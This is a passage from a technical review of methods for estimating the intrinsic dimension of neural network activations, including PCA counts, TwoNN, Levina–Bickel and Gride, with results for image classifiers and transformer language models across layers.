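Another count without a threshold is the effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, describe it as an exponentiated entropy. One first takes the singular values of the centered data, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, and divides each by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. Then

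$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

Like the participation ratio, the effective rank equals k when k axes share the variance equally. In the example, the singular values are in the ratio 2 : 1.41 : 1 : 1, which gives an effective rank of about 3.8. Schulte and Rügamer report the entropy of the eigenvalues, without taking square roots. Exponentiating that entropy would give about 3.4 here.

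The two formulas differ most in how they treat axes with little variance. Suppose the layer also varies along 100 further axes, each with a variance of 0.01, which together account for only a ninth of the total variance. The participation ratio rises from 2.9 to 3.7, because squaring the eigenvalues reduces the relative weight of the small ones. The effective rank rises from 3.8 to about 61, because taking their square roots increases that weight.

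The number of inputs also limits any linear estimate of dimension. A set of n points spans at most n − 1 dimensions, so a linear method can find at most 499 dimensions from 500 photographs, even in a layer of width 4,096.

Curvature inflates linear counts because a bent manifold spreads its variance over more axes than it has dimensions. This is why the circle of hues in the first section had a participation ratio of 2. Half of that circle has a ratio of 1.37, and a quarter, which is nearly straight, has a ratio of only about 1.09. Ripples raise the ratio. If a layer represents hue θ by the sines and cosines of θ, 2θ, 3θ, up to 10θ, all equally large, the participation ratio is 20.

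One remedy, as with the short arcs, is to apply PCA to small regions. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) describes a method by Little and colleagues that computes the eigenvalues for the points inside a ball, then repeats this for larger balls. When the ball is larger than the noise but too small for curvature to matter, a gap separates the first d eigenvalues from the rest, and d is the estimate. Recanatesi and colleagues computed the participation ratio in the same kind of growing ball. Nearest-neighbor methods also work locally, but they don't need to find axes.

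### Two neighbors

If points are spread evenly along a line, the number within distance r of one of them doubles when r doubles. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it is multiplied by 2ᵈ, because the volume of a ball grows as rᵈ. Counting the points within several radii can therefore give an estimate of d, but this takes a great many points.

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) showed in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* that two distances per point are enough to estimate intrinsic dimension. Their estimator, TwoNN ("two nearest neighbors"), uses the distance r₁ from each point to its nearest neighbor, the distance r₂ to its second-nearest neighbor, and their ratio m = r₂/r₁, which is at least 1.

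Suppose the points near the chosen one lie at random, with the same density everywhere. Exactly one of them lies closer than r₂, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The ratio m is greater than t when this point lies inside a smaller ball of radius r₂/t. In d dimensions, the smaller ball has (1/t)ᵈ times the volume of the larger one, so

$$P(m>t)=t^{-d}$$

Half the time, a point on a line has a second neighbor more than twice as far away as its first. This happens a quarter of the time on a sheet, and about once in a thousand times in ten dimensions. The density of the points doesn't affect these probabilities, because crowding the points together shrinks the two distances, r₁ and r₂, by the same factor. The width of the layer doesn't affect them either.

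To get an estimate from N points, one asks which d makes the observed ratios most likely. The formula above gives m a probability density of d·m^(−d−1), so if the ratios are independent, the logarithm of their joint likelihood is

$$N\ln d-(d+1)\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln m_i$$

Its derivative with respect to d is N/d − Σ ln mᵢ, which is zero at

$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln m_i}$$

For example, suppose six points have the ratios 1.10, 1.25, 1.40, 1.05, 1.60 and 1.30. Their logarithms add up to 1.436, and 6/1.436 is about 4.2.

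Six points are far too few for a reliable estimate. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) shows that the formula's estimates are slightly too high on average and that replacing N with N − 1 corrects this, which lowers the estimate here to 3.5. The paper also gives an exact confidence interval, which for these six ratios runs from about 1.5 to 8.1 at the 95% level. The relative error shrinks with the square root of N, so 1,000 independent ratios would determine the dimension to within about 6%, provided the assumptions hold.

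Facco and colleagues fit a line instead of maximizing the likelihood. Taking logarithms of the formula for P(m > t) gives −ln P(m > t) = d·ln t. They plot the observed values of −ln P(m > t) against ln t and estimate d as the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. The plot also helps check the assumptions, since the points should fall on a straight line if the assumptions are right.

A few very large ratios can skew the slope of the fitted line, so Facco and colleagues discard the largest 10%. They tested this on 2,500 points in 20 dimensions whose distances from the center were heavy-tailed, meaning a few points lay very far out. The estimated dimension was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%. Discarding them made almost no difference for data without heavy tails.

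In the same tests, TwoNN gave 2.01 for a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions. PCA would find variance along all three axes. Facco and colleagues also analyzed 598 pictures of a face, each 64 by 64 pixels and so a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The pictures differ in the direction of the light and in the vertical and horizontal angle of the head, so the accepted intrinsic dimension is 3, and TwoNN gave about 3.5.

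### More neighbors, and more distant ones

An older estimator, which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, uses the nearest k neighbors of each point. Let T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ be their distances from a point x, in increasing order. By the same reasoning as before, the k − 1 closer neighbors lie at random in the ball of radius Tₖ, and maximizing the likelihood gives

$$\hat d(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_i(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

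If the four nearest neighbors are at distances 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the three logarithms add up to 0.675, and the estimate at x is 3/0.675, or about 4.4. With k = 2, there is only one logarithm.

This formula gives a separate estimate at each point, and these estimates must be combined. Levina and Bickel took their ordinary average. David MacKay later showed that the correct likelihood calculation uses their harmonic mean, which is the inverse of the average of their inverses. Joshi and colleagues list both options, but the choice can matter a lot when k is small. In the example with six ratios, the ratio 1.05 alone gives an estimate of 20.5, which raises the ordinary average of the six estimates to 7.4. Their harmonic mean is 4.2, the same as the TwoNN estimate.

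Using more neighbors reduces the random error. If all the ratios were independent, using k neighbors per point would reduce it about as much as using two neighbors per point with k − 1 times as many points. But the density then has to be uniform as far as the k-th neighbor, and the ratios aren't fully independent, because overlapping neighborhoods share some distances.

Gride, short for "generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator", compares two more distant neighbors. Denti and colleagues derive it for any pair, but the usual choice is the k-th neighbor and the 2k-th. The ratio m = r₂ₖ/rₖ then has the probability density

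$$f(m)=\frac{d\,(m^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,m^{(2k-1)d+1}}$$

where B is the beta function, which here only makes the total probability equal to 1. With k = 1 the formula reduces to TwoNN's. For larger k, no simple formula gives the most likely d, so a computer searches for it.

Gride is easier to understand when k is large. The ball that reaches the 2k-th neighbor holds about twice as many points as the ball that reaches the k-th, so it has about twice the volume. The ratio of the volumes, mᵈ, is therefore close to 2, and the dimension d is close to ln 2/ln m. If the 64th neighbor is typically 1.15 times as far away as the 32nd, the dimension is about 5.

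Gride is mainly meant to vary the scale, meaning the size of the neighborhood. One computes the estimate using the 1st and 2nd nearest neighbors, then the 2nd and 4th, then the 4th and 8th, and looks for a range of scales over which it stays constant. Facco and colleagues had varied the scale by discarding points at random, which increases the distances between the remaining neighbors but leaves less data for each estimate.

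Doimo compared the two approaches on 20,000 points along a flat spiral, with slight random noise added to both coordinates. Both gave 2 when neighbors were closer than the typical size of the noise, and 1 when they were much farther apart. TwoNN applied after discarding points still favored 2 over 1 when the average distance between neighbors was four times the noise size, while Gride already favored 1 at about three times.

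### Uneven density and samples that aren't independent

All three estimators assume that density is uniform within each neighborhood. Density can differ between neighborhoods, because each ratio comes from a single neighborhood. The assumption is more likely to hold in small neighborhoods, which is the main argument for using only two neighbors.

The estimators also give one number for the whole set of inputs, even if different inputs lie on manifolds of different dimension. Suppose half the points lie on a manifold of dimension 5 and half on one of dimension 20. The average of ln m is 1/d on each manifold, so the overall average is (0.20 + 0.05)/2 = 0.125, and TwoNN estimates the dimension as 1/0.125 = 8.

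TwoNN assumes that the samples are random and independent. Evenly spaced hues on a circle violate this assumption. Each hue has one neighbor on either side at exactly the same distance, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the estimated dimension is infinite. A regular grid of color patches has the same problem, because each patch has several equally close neighbors. Anyone applying TwoNN to a network's color space therefore has to choose the colors at random.

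Near-duplicates, by contrast, lower the estimate. Suppose a data set has dimension 10, so that ln m averages 0.1, but 2% of the points have a near-copy 100 times closer than the next neighbor. For those points ln m is 4.6, which raises the overall average to 0.19 and lowers the estimate to about 5. Discarding the largest values of m, as Facco and colleagues do, protects against this as long as the copies are few.

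Successive states of one process cause a milder version of the same problem. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded a language model's activations at successive steps as it wrote out solutions to math problems, and applied a pooled form of the Levina–Bickel estimator. They searched for each state's neighbors among all the other samples, so the nearest ones may be earlier or later steps of the same solution. The estimate would then partly describe the path of one solution rather than the manifold of all solutions.

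Even when the inputs are independent, the ratios are not quite independent, because two points can be each other's neighbors. This seems to have little effect on the estimates. Denti and colleagues cite earlier work by Allegra and colleagues, who removed the shared neighbors and got much the same results.

### Noise

Noise adds small variations in many directions, which raise the estimate if neighboring points are close enough for those variations to matter. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points on a spiral in three dimensions, with each point's position determined by a single variable, and added random noise to each coordinate. TwoNN estimated the dimension as 2.99 instead of 1.

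Noise can inflate the estimate more when there is more data. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With random subsets of around 1,000 points, TwoNN correctly gave 2. With larger subsets the estimate rose, because neighboring points were so close that the noise accounted for much of the distance between them.

It isn't always obvious what should count as noise. A trained network normally gives the same activations for the same input, so most small variations in its activations reflect real differences between inputs, such as the grain of a photograph. Facco and colleagues give the example of a large molecule with N atoms, whose positions take 3N numbers to describe. With unlimited data, an accurate estimator might report all 3N dimensions, but the molecule can move appreciably in only a few directions. They argue that a useful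 estimate should count only these "soft" directions and stay the same over a range of scales.

Such a range does not always exist. When Doimo analyzed 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1, the estimate rose from about 8 in large neighborhoods to 13 in small ones, and every estimator he tried followed this pattern. He found a similar dependence on scale inside the image classifier ResNet152.

Large neighborhoods can also distort the estimate. If they reach from one layer of a Swiss roll to the next, they mix points that are far apart on the sheet, and the estimate no longer describes the sheet. They can also hide a dimension along which the data extend only a short way. If 500 points fill a rectangle 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide, neighbors are about 2 units apart along its length. This is more than the width, so the estimate is close to 1 even though the rectangle has two dimensions.

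### Too few samples

When the true dimension is high, these estimators usually underestimate it. Doimo drew 32,000 points at random from cubes of known dimension. For a square (dimension 2), Gride gave 1.97 using each point's 1st and 2nd nearest neighbors, and 1.98 using the 16th and 32nd. For a cube of dimension 50, the corresponding estimates were 34 and 30.

Schulte and Rügamer found the same pattern with 5,000 points drawn from balls. The shortfall grew steeply with the true dimension for both TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator with various values of k. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a space with more axes made little difference. The shortfall therefore depends on the manifold's own dimension and hardly at all on the layer's width.

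The number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension. If we split a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 into N equal small cubes, one for each of N points, each small cube has sides of length N^(−1/d), which is roughly the spacing between points. Halving the spacing takes 2ᵈ times as many points.

| True dimension | Rough spacing of 32,000 points | Increase in points needed to halve the spacing | Share of the cube within 0.05 of a face | Average ratio m |
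|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 | 4 times | 19% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 32 times | 41% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1,024 times | 65% | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 10¹⁵ times | 99.5% | 1.02 |

In 50 dimensions, even the nearest neighbor is most of the cube's side away, so a neighborhood covers much of the data set and there's no reason to expect even density inside it. Nearly every point is also close to a face of the cube, beyond which there are no points. As the ball around such a point grows, more and more of it falls outside the cube, and the number of points inside grows more slowly than rᵈ. Slower growth looks like a lower dimension. (Facco and colleagues say that sharp boundaries made TwoNN overestimate the dimension of a cube, but both Doimo's cubes and Schulte and Rügamer's balls gave underestimates.)

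The last column of the table shows why a small disturbance has such a large effect. The average of ln m is 1/d, which is 0.5 in two dimensions and 0.02 in fifty. If uneven density adds 0.01 to this average, the estimate becomes 1/0.51, or 1.96, in two dimensions and 1/0.03, or about 33, in fifty. These are close to Doimo's figures, although the real disturbance may not be the same size in both cases.

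Confidence intervals don't reveal this bias, because they are calculated on the assumption that the model is right. For a data set of dimension 2, Doimo reports a Gride estimate of 1.930 ± 0.001 with k = 256, an interval that excludes the true value. He recommends comparing the observed distribution of ratios with the predicted one, which can at least reveal a very poor fit.

Denti and colleagues advise treating high estimates as lower bounds on the true dimension. This is reasonable for clean data, but noise raises estimates, so an estimate of 30 from noisy activations may exceed the number of dimensions that matter. Comparisons between layers are also safe only if the bias is the same in every layer, which it may not be.

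### The choice of distance

The formulas don't specify how to measure the distance between two sets of activations. Most studies use Euclidean distance, but researchers often compare activations by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them at the origin. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, so 1 minus the cosine seems like a natural distance.

Using it halves the estimated dimension. If a and b are two activation vectors, each rescaled to length 1, then

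$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=2\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

where θ is the angle between them. So 1 minus the cosine is half the *squared* Euclidean distance. The factor of one half cancels in the ratio of two distances, but the square doesn't, and every m becomes m². Since ln m² = 2 ln m, the sum in TwoNN's formula doubles and the estimate falls by half. If the six ratios in the earlier example came from rescaled activations, switching to 1 minus the cosine would turn 4.2 into 2.1.

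The halving is easy to miss because both distances put the neighbors in the same order, so each point keeps the same first and second neighbor. Denti and colleagues prove that, in general, raising all distances to a power q divides the dimension by q. This also applies to Levina–Bickel and Gride. Using the angle θ, or the square root of 1 minus the cosine, avoids the halving.

Rescaling activations to length 1 can also remove a dimension, because two activations that differ only in length become the same point. If a network represented a color's hue by the direction of an activation and its saturation by the length, any distance computed from angles would not depend on saturation.

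Other distances distort the estimate less predictably. *The intrinsic dimension of protein sequence evolution* measures the difference between protein sequences with a distance that cannot exceed 1. This cap squeezed the large distances together, which curved TwoNN's normally straight plot, so the analysis used only neighborhoods much smaller than the cap. The choice of distance sometimes matters less. For 9,512 simulated shapes of a small RNA molecule, Facco and colleagues got a dimension of about 9.5 with one distance and 8.5 with a quite different one.

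The rule about powers also applies to human similarity judgments. If perceived difference grew with the square root of the number of JNDs, the extreme form of diminishing returns from the previous section, q would be one half and the estimated dimension would double. People's ratings of randomly chosen colors that varied in hue, saturation and lightness would then give a dimension of about six instead of three. If diminishing returns affected only large differences, a dense enough sample would still give about three, because TwoNN uses only the smallest distances.

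## What dimensions have been measured, and how do they vary by layer?

Nearest-neighbor estimates for trained networks mostly lie between 5 and a few tens, even in layers with thousands of units. They usually rise and then fall from a network's first layer to its last. Linear estimates can be hundreds of times higher. Both kinds of estimate depend on the inputs as well as the network, so a network's activations have no single dimension.

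### Image classifiers

Two 2019 studies found the rise and fall in intrinsic dimension in convolutional networks, then the standard type of image classifier. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image and outputs one number per filter and position, which makes it very wide. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into categories. According to Doimo, they applied TwoNN to 3,500 of the training images.

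*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) reports that estimates of intrinsic dimension first increased from layer to layer, then fell progressively in the final layers. At the output they were between 13 and 24, depending on the network. The paper gives the width of such networks' layers as roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000.

Networks with a lower estimated dimension in the last hidden layer tended to classify new images more accurately. Ansuini and colleagues found neither this link nor the rise and fall across layers in networks that were untrained or trained on randomly assigned labels. A network can memorize random labels but learns nothing from them that applies to new images, so the low final dimension seems to come from learning real categories. The networks compared for accuracy also differed in depth and design, so the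 correlation doesn't show that a lower dimension makes a network more accurate.

Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019) trained two smaller networks in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*. One sorted small grey pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) with about 91% accuracy. The other, a ResNet, sorted small color photographs (CIFAR-10) with about 88% accuracy. The first network's layers narrowed from 25,088 units to 10, and the second's from 16,384 to 10.

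One study estimated the dimension of each class of images separately and averaged the results. It based its local estimate on nearest-neighbor distances. For its global estimate, it linked each point to its 20 nearest neighbors, measured distances along the links, and took the dimension of the sphere whose distances between points matched them most closely. Both estimates rose in the early layers and fell in the late ones. Much of the fall came from multiplying by the weights. The ReLU function applied afterwards, which replaces negative numbers with zero, raised the dimension by an average factor of 1.16.

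Their untrained networks showed a more complicated pattern than those of Ansuini and colleagues. Before training, convolutional layers already tended to raise the local estimate, and the fully connected layers near the output tended to lower it. Some of the rise and fall can therefore come from the architecture, at least with these estimators. Training raised the local estimate slightly in early layers and lowered it considerably in late ones. In the ResNet, however, training raised the global estimate in every layer.

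Schulte and Rügamer have since repeated the layer analysis on pretrained AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models, and they dispute that the estimates track the true dimension at all.

### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token. Each layer adds to the numbers without changing the length of the list. Joshi and colleagues therefore consider comparisons between layers more reliable in transformers than in convolutional networks, whose layers vary in width.

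Valeriani and colleagues found the rise and fall in two families of transformers, ESM-2 and iGPT. ESM-2 models learn to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, and iGPT models learn to predict images pixel by pixel, with each pixel taking one of 512 colors. The researchers averaged the activations for each protein or image over all positions to get one point, then applied TwoNN to these points.

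With 25,299 proteins, the estimated intrinsic dimension peaked at about 20 in the smallest of three ESM-2 models, 25 in the middle one and 32 in the largest. The peak took up roughly the first third of the layers. The estimate then dropped to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the network, and climbed back toward its starting value in the last layers. The plateau was similar in all three models, although the models' widths ranged from 480 to 2,560. It was also close to the 6 to 12 dimensions Facco and colleagues had found by comparing protein sequences directly.

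On 90,000 ImageNet photographs, the intrinsic dimension of the iGPT models' representations peaked at about 25, 28 and 32, in order of model size. It then fell to about 22 roughly 40% of the way through the network. In the two larger models, it rose again to a second, lower peak near the end. Transformers that reconstruct their input thus finish with a dimension close to the one they started with, whereas image classifiers finish with a low dimension.

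Emily Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in models of ordinary text, the estimated intrinsic dimension peaks in the intermediate layers. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, repeated the test on six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights), three of them not covered by the earlier study. They split 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into five sets of 10,000 and applied TwoNN to the activations at each passage's last token.

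The estimated intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six models and peaked again in the late layers of OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. The five sets gave nearly identical curves, so chance differences between samples can't explain this shape. The estimates were orders of magnitude below the models' widths, which all exceeded 3,500.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) gives exact values for six older and smaller models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The inputs also came from Wikitext, but Mabrok kept the activations at every token, about 1,800 points per layer. In all six models, the TwoNN estimates peaked in the middle layers at 19 to 22 dimensions, which is 1% to 3% of the models' widths. The Levina–Bickel estimates peaked somewhat higher, at 23 to 30, and fell to between 11 and 17 by the final layer.

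Mabrok treats the similar peaks as a regularity across architectures, but the small sample is a reason for caution. The estimators underestimate high dimensions, which makes differences between models look smaller. Many of the points also came from the same passages, so they weren't independent. Even so, within each of the three model families, the larger model had a slightly higher peak on both estimators, consistent with what Valeriani and colleagues found for proteins and images.

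### Linear counts

Linear counts for language models can reach the thousands. Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, measured 58 models from 14 families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The feed-forward part of each layer expands a token's running list into a longer list, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result before adding it back to the running list. Kim analyzed the longer list at about 100,000 tokens.

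For each layer, Kim applied PCA and rebuilt every activation from the first d principal axes. The layer's dimension count is the smallest d at which the rebuilt activations have an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals. The cosine between an activation and its projection is the square root of the share of squared length that the projection keeps, so a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to keeping about 98% of the squared length.

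Qwen2.5-3B needed 61% of its feed-forward width on average, or about 6,700 of 11,008 axes per layer. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.97 reduced this to 43%, or about 4,700.

The profile still often resembled the nearest-neighbor profiles in shape. In 76% of the models, the average count was higher in the middle third of the layers than in the first or last third. The exceptions were mostly models with no more than 1.7 billion parameters and families with fairly flat profiles, such as OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Ansuini and colleagues could not find their rise and fall in convolutional networks when they used PCA, so a linear count may reveal such a profile in one kind of network and miss it in another.

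| Study | Model | Width | Inputs | Estimator | Peak estimate | Location of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | AlexNet, VGG, ResNet | About 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 3,500 photographs | TwoNN | Well above 25 | Before the final layers |
| Valeriani and colleagues | ESM-2, smallest | 480 | 25,299 proteins | TwoNN | About 20 | First third |
| Valeriani and colleagues | ESM-2, largest | 2,560 | 25,299 proteins | TwoNN | About 32 | First third |
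| Valeriani and colleagues | iGPT, smallest | 512 | 90,000 photographs | TwoNN | About 25 | Early layers |
| Baroni and colleagues | Six language models | Over 3,500 | 10,000 passages, last token | TwoNN | Far below width | Middle layers |
| Mabrok | GPT-2 | 768 | About 1,800 tokens | TwoNN; Levina–Bickel | 19.2; 23.1 | Middle layers |
| Mabrok | OPT-125M | 768 | About 1,800 tokens | TwoNN; Levina–Bickel | 19.5; 25.0 | Middle layers |
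| Mabrok | Pythia-160M | 768 | About 1,800 tokens | TwoNN; Levina–Bickel | 21.7; 27.0 | Middle layers |
| Mabrok | GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | About 1,800 tokens | TwoNN; Levina–Bickel | 20.2; 27.0 | Middle layers |
| Mabrok | OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | About 1,800 tokens | TwoNN; Levina–Bickel | 20.9; 29.1 | Middle layers |
| Mabrok | Pythia-1B | 2,048 | About 1,800 tokens | TwoNN; Levina–Bickel | 22.1; 29.8 | Middle layers |
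| Kim | Qwen2.5-3B, feed-forward part | 11,008 | About 100,000 tokens | PCA, cosine 0.99 | About 6,700 (average, not peak) | Middle layers |

Kim also tested whether the linear profile matters to how a model works, using four models as teachers to train smaller copies, each with a fixed total number of feed-forward units. Copies of two Qwen models scored 2.3 to 2.5 percentage points higher on a set of standard tests when the units were divided among layers according to the measured profile than when they were divided equally. For the other two models, whose profiles were flatter, the gain was 0.5 to 0.9 points. Reversing the profile, so that layers with high counts got few units, gave the worst scores for all four models.

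### Why the linear and local counts differ

The estimates in the table differ partly because they measure different things. Kim used the hidden activations inside the feed-forward layers, while the nearest-neighbor studies of text models used the residual stream. But the two methods of counting dimensions can also give very different results on the same set of points.

Suppose a layer represents 1,000 nouns in many contexts. The activations for each noun form a small cluster that varies in 10 dimensions, and the cluster centers lie in 1,000 perpendicular directions. PCA needs 999 axes to capture the differences between the centers, while a nearest-neighbor estimator that uses only neighbors within a cluster gives about 10. Smooth curvature also raises the PCA count above the nearest-neighbor estimate, as with the rippled hue circle. If the activations evenly filled a flat 10-dimensional region,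 both counts would be close to 10. Ansuini and colleagues found a gap between the two counts in their own measurements and concluded that trained networks produce manifolds that are low-dimensional but not necessarily flat.

Directions with little variance further widen the gap between the PCA and local estimates. PCA must count many of them to reach a strict threshold such as 0.99 of the variance, but they add little to the distance between neighbors that are far apart. Some of the gap also arises because the local estimates are too low. If a layer's estimate is 25, its true local dimension could be considerably higher, but underestimation alone is very unlikely to explain the difference between 25 and 6,700.

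The linear count can also be the lower of the two. In one early layer of Qwen2.5-3B, a single PCA axis held at least 99% of the variance. Yet Kim found that the first 10% of the axes, about 1,100, reconstructed the activations with an average cosine similarity of only 0.73. The same PCA therefore gives a dimension of 1 if judged by variance, but well over 1,000 if judged by how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals in direction.

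A few very large activations could produce this result. For example, 999 tokens might have activations of length 1 that point in many directions, while one token has an activation of length 400 that points in a different direction from all of them. The large activation would contribute 160,000 of the total squared length of 160,999, so one axis would hold over 99% of the variance. That axis would not help reconstruct the other 999 activations, each of which counts as much as the large one under the cosine rule.

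### What changes a profile

Longer texts give higher peak estimates. Baroni and colleagues found this pattern across the 100-word passages, artificial sentences of 18 words, and artificial sentences of about 8 to 13 words.

Grammar affects the estimated dimension even when sentence length and nearly all the words stay the same. One set of sentences followed the pattern "the blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting", and another replaced "and" with "that", which nests each clause inside the one before. The nested sentences had higher estimates in all six models. In most of the models, the difference began at or just before the layers where estimates for ordinary passages peak. With only two clauses, the difference was small or absent.

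The variety of words in a sample can reverse a comparison of intrinsic dimension. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared activations at nouns and at prepositions in the model Qwen3-8B. Nouns had clearly higher estimates in nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher estimates.

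To explain the reversal, they built eleven sets of 10,000 examples in which every example ended in a noun. One set used a single noun, another used 10,000 different nouns, and the rest used numbers in between. They estimated each set's intrinsic dimension at six scales with Gride, which compares each point's distances to its k-th and 2k-th nearest neighbors.

In the set with 100 nouns and 100 examples of each, activations for the same noun cluster together, so a point's 99 nearest neighbors are mostly other examples of its own noun. If Gride uses the 32nd and 64th neighbors, it measures how one noun varies with its context, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime. If it uses the 128th and 256th, both belong to other nouns, and it measures how the nouns are arranged, which they call the global regime. With the 64th and 128th, one neighbor is inside the cluster and the other is outside,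 so the estimate describes neither. In general, the shift from the local to the global regime begins when the rank of the farther neighbor reaches the number of examples per word. Osman and colleagues confirmed this prediction in eight models, and the Levina–Bickel estimator gave the same result.

Adding nouns lowers the estimated intrinsic dimension in the local regime, probably because fewer examples of each noun remain, but raises it in the global regime until it levels off.

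The middle peak appeared in both regimes, but a second, sharper peak appeared in late layers only where the two regimes mixed. Osman and colleagues consider the second peak an artifact. Clusters of the same noun loosen toward the end of the network, so neighbors that all came from one noun in the middle layers start to come from several. This could also explain some of the late peaks that Baroni and colleagues saw in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. Their passages could end in any word, so common words would have had many examples and rare ones only one. Nobody seems to have checked this explanation, and it would not obviously apply to the second peak in iGPT, because iGPT's inputs were images.

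The choice of token position also affects the estimates. The last token's activation reflects both the whole passage and its final word. Averaging over positions, as Valeriani and colleagues did, reduces the influence of any one token, while keeping every position mixes tokens that have much preceding context with tokens that have little. Baroni and colleagues saw the effect of the ending in two sentence types with almost the same meaning. Sentences like "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" had higher estimates than sentences like "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" up to about the layer where the estimates peaked. After that, the order reversed in four of the six models, perhaps because only the second type ends inside a nested clause.

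Linear profiles seem less sensitive to the kind of text. Kim measured Qwen3-8B on five English collections and one Chinese one, and the profiles from any two collections correlated at 0.94 or higher. Chinese text raised the average count by about 6% of the width but barely changed the profile's shape. All six samples were large and drew on tokens throughout the text, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that word variety affects nearest-neighbor estimates.

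Much of the profile across layers develops during training. Valeriani and colleagues followed an ESM-2 model through 500,000 training steps. The early peak formed first, and the estimates in the plateau layers dropped substantially only between steps 10,000 and 30,000, while those in the last layers rose toward the value at the input. The largest iGPT model started with a flat profile, and its peak also formed before the dip in the layers that follow. In Kim's linear measurements, the dimension of an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-3B averaged about 91% of the model's width, with no bulge in the middle layers.

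Pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, changes how uneven a profile is more than later training does. Kim measures this unevenness by expressing each layer's count as a share of the width and taking the spread of these shares across layers. The spread grew early in pretraining in 20 of 21 training runs. In some model families it then shrank, by 53% in OLMo-2-7B. Later training on instruction following, code or mathematics changed it by at most 10%.

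### Explanations of the peak

For image classifiers, Recanatesi and colleagues propose that early layers generate many features of the image and later layers keep only those that help to classify it. They attribute the second step to noise in training. A network usually updates its weights after seeing a small random batch of examples, so each update is slightly off. In a simplified network with one hidden layer, they represent this by adding random noise of variance σ² to each output weight. If h is the list of hidden activations for an input, the noise adds σ²‖h‖² to the average squared error of each output. The total over all inputs is then

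$$\text{average error}=\text{error without noise}+\sigma^2\sum_{\text{inputs}}\lVert h\rVert^2$$

Activity in any direction increases the second term, but only activity in directions that the output weights use can reduce the first. The total is therefore lowest when there is no activity in the other directions, so the dimension falls. A task that needs extra dimensions to separate the classes tends to raise it. This argument could explain why networks discard irrelevant detail, but real training noise is correlated across weights, and the exact solution is for a network with linear hidden units.

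Valeriani and colleagues describe three stages in transformers that reconstruct their input. The network first expands the data into more dimensions, then compresses it into a form that captures its meaning, and finally restores the detail it needs for the output. In their experiments, information about the category of an image or the evolutionary relatedness of proteins emerged as the estimated intrinsic dimension fell, and was clearest in the layers after the peak where the estimate was low.

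Cheng and colleagues instead link the peak to abstraction. Baroni and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues found that language models first become able to do complex linguistic tasks in the layers around the peak. Baroni and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer's activations to detect, for example, whether two neighboring words had been swapped. Accuracy tended to be highest within the peak, although the results were noisy. They also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next word for the "and" and "that" sentences. In four of the six models, removing a layer within the peak changed the predictions especially often.

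These two accounts place the most abstract representations at different points of the profile. Both may be right about their own models, since judging whether a sentence is grammatical could require more independent features than categorizing a photograph. The removal experiment supports the idea that the peak layers are important, but it doesn't show that their high dimension makes them so. Baroni and colleagues say that the mechanism linking dimension to linguistic complexity has yet to be found.

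Mabrok suggests that the estimated dimension rises as early layers combine each token with its context, and falls as later layers prepare to predict the next token. Osman and colleagues found that the dimension within clusters of a single noun peaks in the middle layers. This fits the first half of Mabrok's explanation, because the examples in such a cluster differ only in the text before the noun.

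## Do these estimates track the dimension of the representation?

All the explanations of the peak assume that a representation gains dimensions in a network's early layers, but Schulte and Rügamer argue that it can't. Estimators are already known to underestimate high dimensions. If Schulte and Rügamer are right, the estimates also rank the layers incorrectly, because they rise in the early layers, where the true dimension cannot.

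### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

The argument needs a definition of dimension that doesn't depend on any estimator. Schulte and Rügamer mainly use the pointwise dimension. Let μ(B(x, r)) be the probability that a random input's activations land within distance r of the point x. The pointwise dimension at x is

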